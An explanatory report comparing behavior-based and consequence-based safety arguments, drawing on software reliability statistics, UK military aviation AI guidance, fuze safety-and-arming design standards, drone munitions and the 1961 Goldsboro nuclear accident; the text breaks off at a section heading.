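# Safety arguments that rest on independent safeguards instead of predicted system behavior

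## Two ways to argue that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) have begun to write them too. Much of the argument usually concerns what the system will do. This approach works when engineers can test the system in the conditions it will meet, but it is less reliable when those conditions are too dangerous to reproduce or when an enemy can influence them. The alternative is to show that separate devices, rules or people limit the harm whatever the system does.

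The YFQ-44A is a current example. Anduril builds this uncrewed jet for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is meant to send semi-autonomous aircraft into combat beside crewed fighters. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time, using an inert missile against a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The test took place in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, after earlier flights had checked how the aircraft handled with inert weapons aboard and whether it carried out operator commands correctly in simulation (US Air Force, 2026, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, DVIDS). In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions for simulated combat tasks and left the onboard software to work out the maneuvers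 (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*).

These precautions are sensible, but they leave the hardest conditions untested, and those are the conditions in which a mistaken shot would kill people. Nobody can stage a battle with live warheads, real enemy pilots, jammed radio links and a stray airliner often enough to count the errors.

### The two arguments and the formula behind them

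The makers of such an aircraft can argue for its safety in two ways. A behavior-based argument is that the system will not do the dangerous thing, in this case that the software will not command a launch at a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Evidence for this would include test flights, simulations and analysis of the software. A consequence-based argument is that harm will stay limited even if the system does the dangerous thing. In a hypothetical design, if the software commanded a launch at an airliner, a circuit it cannot reach might hold the missile on its rail until an operator sends a signal, or the missile might destroy itself before leaving a cleared area.

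The Air Force already relies on something of this kind. According to the news release on DVIDS, only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. How much protection this gives depends on whether the aircraft is physically able to release a weapon without the operator, which a policy statement does not establish.

The circuit, the self-destruct device and the operator are all safeguards. A safeguard is a device, program, rule or person that stops or limits harm when the main system misbehaves. A demand, a term from reliability engineering, is an occasion on which the main system misbehaves and a safeguard has to work. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. This system acts only when the reactor enters a potentially unsafe condition, so engineers rate it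 by its probability of failure on demand rather than its failures per hour.

With these terms the two arguments fit into one formula, for a single mission or any other stated period in which at most one demand is likely:

probability of harm = probability of a demand × probability that all safeguards fail, given that demand

Suppose the software commands a wrong launch in one mission out of 1,000, and the safeguards miss one wrong launch out of 1,000. Harm then follows in one mission out of a million. A behavior-based argument relies on reducing the probability of a demand, for example by showing that better software commands a wrong launch only once in 10,000 missions. A consequence-based argument relies on reducing the probability that all safeguards fail, and requires no claim about the software. In its purest form, it assumes that the probability of a demand is 1, as designers of fuzes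 do.

Most real safety cases combine both kinds of argument, and the formula shows how much each contributes. In the example, if an engineer stops trusting the software entirely and sets the probability of a demand to 1, the estimated risk rises to harm in one mission out of 1,000. That is a thousand times worse than the original claim, so half of the argument, in orders of magnitude, depended on predicting the software's behavior.

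The words "given that demand" matter in the formula because the circumstances that lead the software into error may also disable a safeguard. Engineers therefore ask for independence, meaning that the failure of the system or of one safeguard does not make another safeguard more likely to fail. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands will both fail once in a million demands. This calculation does not hold for common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes two or more components fail. If the operator's radio link and the missile's self-destruct receiver draw on one power supply, a power cut disables both, and multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates the chance of losing both.

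### What testing can establish

Arithmetic makes it hard to test an aircraft until its good behavior is beyond doubt. Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and no trial affects another. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, gives the chance of at least one failure in n trials as 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n.

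If n trials have produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is conventionally the value at which such a run would have had a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound is p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. For the single missile shot of July 2026, n is 1, which is too small for the approximation. The exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so one successful firing by itself rules out very little.

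Aviation standards are much stricter than one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini cite the best-known requirement, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in civil transport aircraft. If a system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft carrying it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many other systems on board.

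Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test to that level. They considered a system allowed to fail in one ten-hour mission out of a billion, or once every ten billion hours on average. A tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. One failure is the minimum needed for an estimate, and a statistically sound estimate would take longer.

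Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives, to calculate what a failure-free test implies about future reliability. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of surviving another 1,000, and a tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. A strong prior belief would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend largely on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 has to believe in the million hours more or less from the outset.

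Such a belief might rest on the developers' record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that such records are also too short to provide strong evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and nothing else is known, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the expected probability that the next one fails is still 1/12.

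Finding and repairing faults doesn't help much either. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs and extrapolated the trend of improvement to the failure rate required in aviation. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so on a strict reading every software update resets n to zero.

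There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight control receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing cannot be shortened this way. Computers have also become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that testers could now simulate very long periods of operation. They also objected to readers who thought they had set one numerical limit for all software, since what a tester can claim depends on the system and the available evidence. But they added that fast simulation shifts the doubt to the simulated environment and the procedure that judges whether each output was correct. Three million simulated engagements, for example, would show how a combat aircraft performs against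 the simulated enemy, which might not behave like a real one.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

Everything so far assumes that the trials resemble real use, as Littlewood and Strigini deliberately assumed in their calculation. Without that assumption, the trials are considerably weaker evidence of safety.

Let w be the share of missions that take place in untested conditions. Completing n trials without a failure limits the failure rate in tested conditions to about 3/n, but the failure rate in untested conditions could still be anything up to 1. The best overall bound is therefore roughly 3/n + w. If one mission in a hundred meets a kind of jamming that the testers never reproduced, the bound is still about 1% after ten million clean trials, because more of the same testing cannot reduce w. In war, w also depends partly on an opponent, who has every reason to look for conditions that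 the testers missed.

Engineers can infer that a bridge that holds forty tonnes will hold twenty. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this inference relies on continuity, meaning that a small change in load produces a small change in response, and on knowing which quantity counts as the load. Software generally meets neither condition. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one operating environment and compare it with another's. They therefore held that testers could not measure reliability in one environment and predict it in a different one. This does not make the worst case likely, but an argument for good behavior in untested conditions needs some support other than the trials.

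The consequence-based argument requires different tests. Even if engineers cannot stage the battle, they can repeatedly command a wrong launch on the ground and count how often the blocking circuit holds. Showing that the circuit fails at most once in 1,000 such demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing two independent safeguards to that standard takes about 6,000 trials and supports a combined failure rate of at most one in a million demands, with at least 90% confidence. Showing the same rate by testing the whole system directly would take three million trials in conditions that nobody could arrange.

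For this argument to hold, the staged demands must resemble real ones, which is easier to argue for a simple circuit than for a program that interprets a battle. The safeguards must also be independent, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish independence between separately written programs at such low failure rates.

Still, one way out of the impasse that Littlewood and Strigini named was to design a system's surroundings so that its software does not need extreme reliability. Their example was British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who needed a better figure had to add separate safety mechanisms. Extreme requirements are hard to keep avoiding, however. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British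 reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement 20 years before for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Showing that a safeguard meets such a target takes three billion failure-free trials, so the safeguard itself now needs the extreme reliability that this approach was meant to avoid.

### A regulator changes its advice

Britain's military air safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, has had to advise developers on AI while these difficulties remain unsolved. Its 2024 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*, covered AI that directly affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The Authority conceded that the necessary standards did not exist and said that its existing principles would apply in the meantime, chiefly that risk to life must be tolerable and as low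 as reasonably practicable. Developers who could not show compliance, because standards were missing or the AI was too unpredictable, were to argue from those principles in the aircraft's safety case and gather evidence through "rigorous trials, testing and evaluation processes". The Authority also called for fail-safe modes, but it relied mainly on trials, and trials of an unpredictable system can support only modest claims about the conditions that testers were able to create.

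In October 2025 the Military Aviation Authority replaced that notice with *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which gives different advice. It says that verifying correct performance by testing in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible, and tells developers to acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously and to mitigate the effects. It also advises designers to reduce how much depends on the AI. It suggests, for example, a safety monitor, built by traditional techniques, that keeps the behavior of the whole system within bounds. For uncrewed aircraft whose safety functions continue to adapt in use, it mentions "safety net" architectures, manual overrides and kill switches.

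This is a move toward consequence-based argument, but far from a complete one. The Military Aviation Authority still wants developers to set performance targets for AI components and to show, with confidence that matches the risk, that the components meet them. It also still wants trials, now followed by monitoring in service for evidence that the system is unsafe. It doesn't specify how reliable a safety monitor has to be or how to show that the monitor and the AI will not fail together.

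The 2025 notice was still current on 25 August 2026, when the regulator last updated its list of *MAA regulatory notices (RN)*. Notices of this type are guidance and do not have the force of regulation. In its programme of work for 2026/27, the Military Aviation Authority (2026) announced further guidance on AI and autonomy, which it also expects to be advisory.

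## Fuzes: assuming the trigger will fire

A fuze sets off the main charge of a munition. It must do this at the target but not while people are shipping, loading or firing the weapon. To show that a fuze meets the second requirement, engineers use an almost purely consequence-based argument. They assume that the trigger will fire at the worst moment and show that the main charge will still almost certainly not explode.

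In *Proving Fuze Safety*, Redington (2024), an engineer in the US Army's fuze division, traces the method to accidents. Most fuzes up to the First World War relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. Second World War fuzes introduced the rule that two independent physical conditions must be present before a fuze can arm. Redington adds that most such rules came about because soldiers and civilians had died.

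### A barrier with two locks

The fuze's safety and arming device enforces this rule. It relies on a difference in sensitivity between explosives. A primary explosive such as lead azide detonates after a small shock or a little heat, while a secondary explosive needs a much stronger shock. A weapon with a conventional detonator needs both, because a weak electrical pulse can set off only the primary explosive. The detonation then passes through a chain of less sensitive charges, the explosive train, to the warhead.

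A mechanical barrier interrupts this train until the weapon is well on its way, as Fowler explains in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (1999), a guide for new engineers at the US Navy's weapons center at China Lake. If the detonator fires early, the barrier stops the detonation wave and the warhead stays intact.

Fowler describes a missile fuze in which a rotor holds the explosive train out of line, and two locks hold the rotor. At launch, the missile's electrical power drives a solenoid that withdraws one lock. The launch also pulls a wire out of a pressure probe, which then extends into the airstream. Air pressure from the missile's motion pushes a piston against springs. The piston completes its stroke only if the missile is moving fast enough. Completing the stroke loads an arming spring and releases the other lock. The spring turns the rotor, and an escapement, like the one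 in a clock, slows the turn. When the rotor reaches the end of its travel, the explosive train is in line, the detonators are in the firing circuit and a ball locks the rotor in place. The fuze is now armed, and the next firing signal will set off the warhead.

The slow turn gives the missile time to reach safe separation, the distance at which its explosion would no longer seriously endanger the people who launched it. The Army defines this as the distance at which there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a fragment with even odds of breaking exposed skin hits the launch crew, according to a 2011 briefing by its fuze safety chairman (Janow, in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*).

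### The electronic version

Many newer fuzes have no moving barrier. An electronic safety and arming device contains only secondary explosives, so the explosive train can be permanently in line. The device keeps the fuze safe by withholding the energy needed to start the train. The usual initiator is an exploding foil, a thin metal layer vaporized by a very fast high-voltage pulse. The US military's fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires that no voltage below 500 volts can set off the initiator. Janow looked into the origin of that figure and believed it was simply the "lowest voltage everyone present could agree to".

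In Fowler's generic design, three switches keep power away from the capacitor that stores the firing pulse. One static switch closes when the device senses launch, and another closes when the device senses a different condition after launch. Once the weapon has had time to reach safe separation, a dynamic switch starts to open and close rapidly, and a transformer turns the resulting pulses into the high voltage that charges the capacitor.

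The dynamic switch is there because switches often fail by sticking closed. A static switch that sticks closed lets current through, but a dynamic switch that sticks in either position leaves the capacitor uncharged, because a transformer passes no steady current. Janow's guidelines also ban any clock in the device whose frequency could drive this switch by accident. Hughes (2011) noted in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* that a device of this kind is safe without power, so designers should apply power as late in the launch as practical.

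Both designs need a precise definition of "armed". *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) quotes the current standard's definition. A fuze with a barrier counts as armed once the barrier's position would let at least 0.5% of detonations through, at 95% confidence. An electronic fuze counts as armed once the energy available to the initiator reaches the highest level at which the initiator is rated not to fire. A fuze therefore counts as armed once an explosion is a realistic possibility, well before one is likely. Fowler also treats any unintended arming as a safety failure, even if nothing explodes.

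### What the standard requires

The Navy issued the first MIL-STD-1316 in 1967. The current version, Revision F, dates from 2017, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that it was still valid. The standard's central requirement is at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming. Different environments, meaning physical conditions such as acceleration, spin or air pressure, must release them. At least one feature must depend on something that happens only after the weapon has started to move.

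Army reviewers read "different" strictly. Under Janow's guidelines, velocity and acceleration do not count as two environments, since a weapon that has one will soon have the other. Two locks that both respond to the shock of firing are also unacceptable, except in rockets whose stages burn at distinct times. The guidelines also favor environments over events inside the munition, such as an unplugged cable or a signal that guidance is working, because the munition can produce an event by mistake. Fowler gives the example of a thermal battery, which sometimes activates on its own. A fuze that treated battery power as proof of launch would lose a safety feature whenever that happened.

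The standard also limits how often the safety system may fail. Redington lists the limits for launched munitions:

| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

"Functioning" means that the explosive train goes off. These are rates per fuze, not per hour. In *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision, the pre-launch limit applies from manufacture to the deliberate start of the arming sequence, a period that can last 20 years or more.

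The arming limit loosens after launch, probably because the locks are supposed to release then, leaving fewer to prevent early arming. The limit on functioning stays at one in a million while the shell is in the tube, where it would explode next to the crew. The two limits can differ because a shell that arms too soon in the tube still needs a firing signal to explode.

The safety requirements are all much stricter than the requirement that the weapon work. Fowler puts the reliability target for a safety and arming device at up to 99.5%, which allows one failure in 200. Designers can therefore accept many duds in exchange for safety, and they want the fuze to stay safe when a component breaks.

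### One in a thousand, twice

Fowler considers it too expensive to test finished devices for a failure rate of one in a million. Requiring two safety features makes the problem easier, because two independent features that each fail once in 1,000 fuzes together meet that limit. A rate of one in 1,000 can be tested and is close to the reliability the device needs anyway. But Fowler warns that designers may multiply the two rates only if the features are strictly independent.

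He illustrates the danger with an electronic device that has three input wires. It interprets 28 volts on the first as missile power, 15 volts on the second as the intention to launch, and 10 volts on the third as the missile's first maneuver. Although the inputs appear to represent separate conditions, each is only a direct-current voltage. If a single stray 28-volt signal couples into the wires, the device reacts as though the missile had launched and maneuvered, and both safety features fail at once.

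Fowler called this a common-mode failure. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) uses that term only for failures that take the same form, whatever their causes. In this later terminology, Fowler's stray voltage is a common-cause failure.

A small shared cause can dominate the total. Suppose, as an illustration, that a stray voltage reaches both inputs in one fuze out of 100,000. The probability that both features fail is then about

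1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 11/1,000,000,

which is eleven times the limit, though each feature still passes its own test at one in 1,000. Improving the features would barely help. If both became ten times better, the total would fall only from eleven in a million to about ten. Testing them separately would never reveal the problem either, because the stray voltage matters only when it reaches both.

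Fowler accepts that total independence is impossible. Two mechanical locks in one housing, for example, both depend on the housing. Designers can look for shared causes and remove as many as they can. Hughes describes rules for fuzes whose safety features all depend on logic chips. At least two features must use dissimilar kinds of chip, and their logic must be physically and functionally separate. The draft of Revision F that Janow presented in 2012 also required at least two separate logic devices. The dependence that remains after such steps is hard to measure, and engineers have built models to estimate it.

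The figure of one in 1,000 needs support too, and routine production tests provide little. In the program Fowler describes, an independent laboratory tests a random sample of 15 devices from each production lot. If all 15 work, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 18%. Fowler concedes that the sample is too small to describe the lot statistically. The argument relies instead on experts having checked the design and inspectors having checked whether each device matches it. He also reports a failure that nobody had foreseen. A technician hardened a latch by mistake and told nobody, and the metal developed cracks too fine to see. The latch later broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had passed every test in the military's fuze testing standard.

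The figures in a safety analysis are largely engineering estimates. Redington lists conservative engineering judgment first among their sources, followed by software tools, historical documents and a military handbook on electronic components. He says the main purpose of the calculation is to show that no single failure can defeat the design, and that an analysis relying on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point.

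### Giving the software a failure probability of 100%

The calculation uses a fault tree. The analyst puts the event to avoid, such as an explosion before safe separation, at the top. Below it, the analyst draws the failures that could cause it and joins them with logic gates. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. For two independent failures with probabilities A and B, an AND gate gives A × B and an OR gate gives A + B − A × B.

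Software is difficult to fit into a fault tree. A modern trigger may combine several sensors, a processor and thousands of lines of code, and Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing cannot establish a very low failure rate for a program like that. Redington instead has the analyst assign the software trigger a failure probability of 100%, remove everything below it in the tree and check whether the remaining gates still meet the limit.

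Take a hypothetical fuze with a software trigger and a barrier held by two independent locks, each of which fails once in 1,000 fuzes. An early explosion requires a false firing signal AND an open barrier. With the trigger at 100%, the probability is

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The fuze just meets the pre-launch limit without any claim about the software. If the developers had claimed that the program sends a false signal in only one fuze out of 1,000, the result would have been one in a billion. By leaving that claim out, the analyst accepts a result 1,000 times higher but doesn't have to defend the claim.

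The simplification is sound because the probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. An early explosion cannot be more likely than an open barrier, however often the trigger fires by mistake. An analyst who assumes the worst about the trigger can therefore overstate the risk but not understate it. The assumption also holds when the program changes, because new code cannot raise the rate of false signals above the maximum that the analysis already assumes.

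Redington lets analysts remove the branch only where an AND gate joins it to something that rarely fails, and where the result still meets the limit. Under an OR gate, the same 100% would make the top event certain. He also warns against the common shortcut of adding probabilities at an OR gate, which works only when they are small. With a 5% chance of a hardware fault and a 100% chance of a software fault, adding gives a meaningless 105%, while the full formula gives 100%.

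The probability of an open barrier must also include every case in which the software itself opens it. If the same program also reports the launch, and so releases one of the two locks, then assuming the worst about the program means setting that lock's failure probability to 100% as well. Only the other lock is left, and the estimated risk rises to one in 1,000, a thousand times the limit. An analyst who put the software's failure probability at 100% as the trigger but trusted it as the launch detector would underestimate the risk.

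Fuze designers had recognized this problem well before Redington's briefing. Fowler considers a missile whose guidance computer tracks the flight and sends the fuze two signals as proof of launch. The fuze cannot tell a true signal from one sent by a faulty computer, so the computer would need a safety failure rate of no more than one in a million. Fowler calls that prohibitively expensive in most cases and advises designers to avoid the arrangement. In a similar case in Lalbahadur's quiz, the guidance processor confirms that an accelerometer has sensed 10 g for eight seconds. The quiz treats this signal as an invalid arming environment. Janow's guidelines allow raw sensor data to pass through the guidance computer, provided the computer does not alter it and the fuze processes it.

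The safety features of an electronic fuze also contain logic, and analysts can't assume that this logic will fail, because no other safeguard would be left. *MIL-STD-1316E* therefore returns to predicting behavior here, and calls for detailed analysis and testing wherever software directly controls or removes a safety feature. This is a much smaller task than predicting what a targeting program will do, and the rules Hughes describes keep it small. Each safety feature must use the simplest logic device that can practically do the job, the device must not be reprogrammable in service, and designers must disclose and assess every function it contains.

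A fault tree can also be incomplete. Redington says that safety-critical systems fail in new ways despite rigorous analysis, and that most of these failures involve people. He traces the early end of a Space Shuttle mission in 1997 to a technician who had not followed an instruction to cut some strings with scissors. He concludes that safety depends "on the quality of the assumptions made in the analysis".

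### What 175,000 devices can show

The Navy's Mark Series of mechanical safety and arming devices began with one for the Terrier missile in 1957. By 1999, Fowler reports, the Navy had placed more than 175,000 of them in service without a safety failure. He credits this largely to their use of launch acceleration as an arming condition.

With no failures in 175,000 devices, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 58,000. This is strong evidence by engineering standards, but the bound is still 17 times the pre-launch limit of one in a million. The chance of seeing no failures would be about 84% if the devices just met the limit, and about 17% even if their failure rate were ten times higher.

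The calculation also treats the whole family as one product with one failure rate, and it assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. An explosion in a magazine is hard to miss, but a rotor could move out of its safe position while the missile is in storage without anyone noticing, and that is a safety failure by Fowler's definition. Fowler also counts devices placed in service, not launches or accidents, and most weapons never go through a fire, a serious fall or a false firing signal that would test their safeguards.

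The record is in one respect better evidence than a fault tree, because it covers the devices as factories actually built them and sailors handled them, including mistakes that no analyst had imagined. Together, those mistakes cannot have caused noticeable failures much more often than once in 58,000 devices. But this limit applies only to similar devices in similar use, and many new weapons lack the condition that Fowler credits for the record.

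### After arming

All of these limits end at safe separation, which *MIL-STD-1316E* describes as the point where friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection. After that point the barrier is open, as it has to be for the weapon to work, and a false firing signal sets off the warhead. In the formula from the start of this report, the probability that all safeguards fail is now 1, so the probability of harm equals the probability of a demand. Assuming a 100% chance that the trigger fires did not weaken the safety argument before arming, but now it would imply a certain explosion.

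Fowler notes that the safety requirements of MIL-STD-1316 normally do not apply to the function that detects the target. If the guidance system mistakes a bus for a truck full of soldiers, a weapon whose fuze meets every limit in the table can destroy the bus without violating the standard.

This boundary matters more as software takes over target detection. Barth (2026) reports in *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* that fuzes now include AI features for detecting targets. The safety and arming device can protect the launch crew from errors in this software even if no one understands how the software works, but it cannot protect people near the target, so the safety argument for them still depends on how well the software behaves.

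Designers can extend a fuze's protection farther from the gun to some extent. Janow describes shells that burst in the air over or behind an obstacle, often after passing over friendly troops. The preferred design senses the launch but does not complete arming until it receives a command at the burst point. This gives troops under the flight path much the same protection as the gun crew, but the fuze still does not protect people at the burst point.

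### Drones without a launch shock

Fowler regards launch acceleration as an almost ideal arming condition for a mechanical device. The fuze can sense it with its own parts, and nothing in storage or transport resembles it. It lasts long enough to confirm that the weapon has traveled a safe distance, and it can supply the energy that moves the barrier. But he points out that a device armed by acceleration is useless on a munition that never exceeds 1 g, and a small quadcopter that lifts off gently may barely exceed that. Bombs also have few distinctive conditions after release, so Fowler says their safety systems tend to be much more complex than those of guided missiles.

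For munitions that a drone drops, the fall itself might serve as the signal to arm. In November 2026 the US Army presented a clip-on kit that adds a fuze function and fins to standard mortar rounds. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army MALET kit turns mortar rounds into drone munitions* (2026), the kit was meant to let soldiers drop the rounds without modifying them or removing safety mechanisms by hand. In principle, a fuze could detect free fall because an accelerometer reads close to zero while falling. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 100 meters lasts about 4.5 seconds, while a round dropped by accident from 1.5 meters falls for about half a second, so a timer could tell them apart. It could not tell a released round from one still attached to a drone that has lost power and is falling on its own troops. The fuze would need a further condition, such as a direct sign that the round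 has left its rack.

For drones that carry their warheads into the target instead of releasing them, designers have relied on the operator to arm the fuze. *Nammo's UAS-specific Fuze and Modular Warhead featured at SOF Week 2025* (McHale, 2025) describes a drone fuze from the Norwegian manufacturer Nammo that can be armed in two ways. The operator can twist the back of the device and get clear during a safety delay, or arm the fuze electronically in flight and make it safe again if no target appears, so that the drone can return.

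Both methods are practical, but they offer weaker evidence of a launch than acceleration does. A timer runs whether or not the drone has taken off. An electronic command shows that someone wanted to arm the fuze, or that a circuit produced the command by mistake, but it doesn't indicate where the drone is. Fowler's missile fuze locks in the armed position, which is acceptable because a missile never comes back. A drone that returns flies toward its crew, so its fuze has to become safe again before the drone is close, and the crew need a way to know that it has.

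A fuze could sense other conditions, such as airspeed on a fast fixed-wing drone or the change in air pressure with height. None is as distinctive as the shock of a missile launch, since wind can produce a similar airspeed reading and a drive up a mountain can produce a similar pressure change. Combining several conditions would help, provided the readings do not all reach the fuze through the same computer.

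Fowler advised against having a drone's flight computer send the fuze its speed, height and position, although this is easy because the computer already has them. If the flight computer both reports the takeoff and relays the operator's command, then assuming the worst about its software means assuming that both locks open, which leaves nothing to limit the harm. Encoding the signals is a partial remedy. Fowler describes a guidance computer that passes on unique information from the sensors, which the fuze can check. The code must then be secure enough that a malfunctioning computer could not produce a valid signal for something that never happened. Nuclear weapon designers took a similar idea much further in devices called strong links.

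Some drone makers are adopting the electronic device. The American company Vector supplies one as the interface between its drones and their munitions, according to Military Times' *Vector, Nammo expand push to mass-produce armed drones* (2026). The device's three switches would protect a drone crew as well as they protect a missile crew only if the signals that close them are as hard to produce by accident on a drone as on a missile.

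### Standards in 2026

The US military is revising its rules with these weapons in mind. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) reported in August, in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, that work had begun on Revision G of MIL-STD-1316. They listed unmanned munitions and AI among the developments affecting the standards. They also presented JOTP-057, new guidelines for remotely controlled fuzing systems, including recoverable ones for armed drones. Use of JOTP-057 is optional and depends on the weapon, while MIL-STD-1316 remains mandatory. A related NATO standard was due for ratification in September. Guidance on fault trees, which Redington had described as poorly documented, was still in preparation.

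The reviewers also have less time. A July 2025 memo from the Secretary of War requires weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones. The boards can still refuse, so the deadline does not itself lower the standard. But development has also sped up. In early 2026 an Army team took a drone-delivered warhead from concept to live fire in two weeks, its project manager said in the Department of War's *Braker Breakthrough* (2026). Thirty days is enough to find a single point of failure in a well-documented design, but it leaves little time to investigate the unexpected results that Fowler considered critical to understanding how a device will perform over its life.

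Reusing fuzes that have already passed review can save time. The National Armaments Consortium is an association of companies and universities working on common drone fuzes. Its head, Ben Harris, told DefenseScoop in *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026) that modified versions of proven systems could be ready in about 12 months. ExecutiveGov's *Army DEVCOM Armaments Advances Plug-and-Play Drone Lethality* reports that companies at a September webinar on drone munitions asked about efforts to standardize the safety review criteria. A common fuze would spare each drone maker from designing its own, but Janow cautioned that Army certification covers only a specific fuze in a specific application. Moving a proven fuze from a missile to a quadcopter changes the conditions that release its locks, so the evidence for those locks has to be gathered again.

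## Nuclear weapons in fires and crashes

A missile fuze can detect a launch from the missile's acceleration, but a nuclear bomb's sensors give much the same readings when it falls out of a broken bomber as when it is deliberately released. A crash may also burn the bomb, crush it or press live wires against it, in combinations that no designer can list in advance. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety systems of US nuclear weapons, eventually stopped trying to predict how a weapon's circuits would behave in such conditions. They chose to rely on a few simple parts that should prevent a detonation whatever the rest of the weapon does.

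Crews kept the nuclear material for early weapons in a separate capsule until shortly before use, so an accident could set off only the conventional explosive. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, which leave the factory with their nuclear material inside and are ready for immediate use. A briefing officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). But a Sandia study the next year described nuclear safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

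### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons. The bomber was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed aircraft aloft in case of a surprise attack.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a once-secret 1987 review in which Sandia's R. N. Brodie reconstructs the accident. Each bomb had a pin that the crew could pull from the cockpit with a lanyard. As the aircraft broke apart, its twisting weapons bay pulled the pin from one bomb, which armed an electrical generator inside it. The bomb's fall from the bay then drew out a cable and made the generator supply power. Pressure-sensitive switches operated during the descent, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush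 switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate because the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to safe.

Arms Control Wonk (2013) reported that Sandia's Parker Jones later counted three of the bomb's four safety devices as failures. Yet most of the parts in this sequence responded correctly to a fall. They could not distinguish an accidental release from a deliberate one.

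The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sandia's 1961 investigation, the impact turned the indicator on the bomb's switch from "safe" to "armed". It also broke the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation. Brodie wrote that the conventional explosive detonated, but *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) says that no explosion occurred.

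The larger dispute is about how close the first bomb came to a nuclear detonation. The US government long suggested that there had been little or no danger, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. Jones wrote eight years after the crash that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, some could say the bomb had worked as designed, and others could say that all but one switch had operated.

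Both descriptions fit the facts, so the disagreement is about how far anyone should have trusted the last switch. According to the film, switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in some 30 incidents. Estimating a probability from that figure would require knowing how many switches were in service and what they went through. Still, it is hard to call the margin comfortable. On the second bomb, the crash itself moved the switch to "armed", and the bomb stayed safe partly because of accidental damage.

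### Why nobody could predict the circuits

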